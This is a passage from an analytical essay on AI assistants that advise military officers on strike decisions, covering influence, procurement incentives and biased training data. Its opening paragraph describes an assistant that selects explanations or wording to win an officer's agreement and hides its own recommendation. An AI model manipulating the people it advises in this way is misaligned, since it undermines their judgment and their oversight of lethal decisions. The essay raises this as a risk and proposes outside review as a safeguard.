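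Even a well-trained assistant influences the decision, because it chooses which objection to mention and when to hide its own recommendation. The techniques can also be used to win agreement, and Shu and colleagues cite earlier work that used a model of human behaviour to select explanations that would lead people to follow an AI's recommendation. A network that predicts when an officer will spot an error can also predict which wording will get the officer to sign. Outsiders could not easily tell how a force had used it, so someone other than the supplier and the command that wants the targets should see the training reward and the test results. A debate or a plain list of dated sources leaves the officer more freedom than a hint written to produce a particular answer, even if the hint does better in a trial.

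Buyers may not want a model trained this way. A force aiming for a thousand decisions an hour will value each minute highly, and officers may dislike a system that keeps asking them questions. A supplier competing on speed or satisfaction would drop the questions first. A contract that required a minimum error catch rate, measured in exercises before delivery, would at least stop suppliers from selling faster systems that let more errors through.

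The hardest problem is that few wartime decisions have a known right answer to train on. Staffs often don't learn what was in a building they hit, and a commander who refuses a strike may never find out whether that was correct. Similarly, Liang and colleagues' shoppers learned nothing more if they didn't buy. If a force trained its assistant on its wartime record, it would have outcomes mainly for approved strikes, and many of those would come from the same analysts and databases that had supported the strike. An assistant trained on the outdated database entry for the school at Minab would have treated the approval of that strike as correct.
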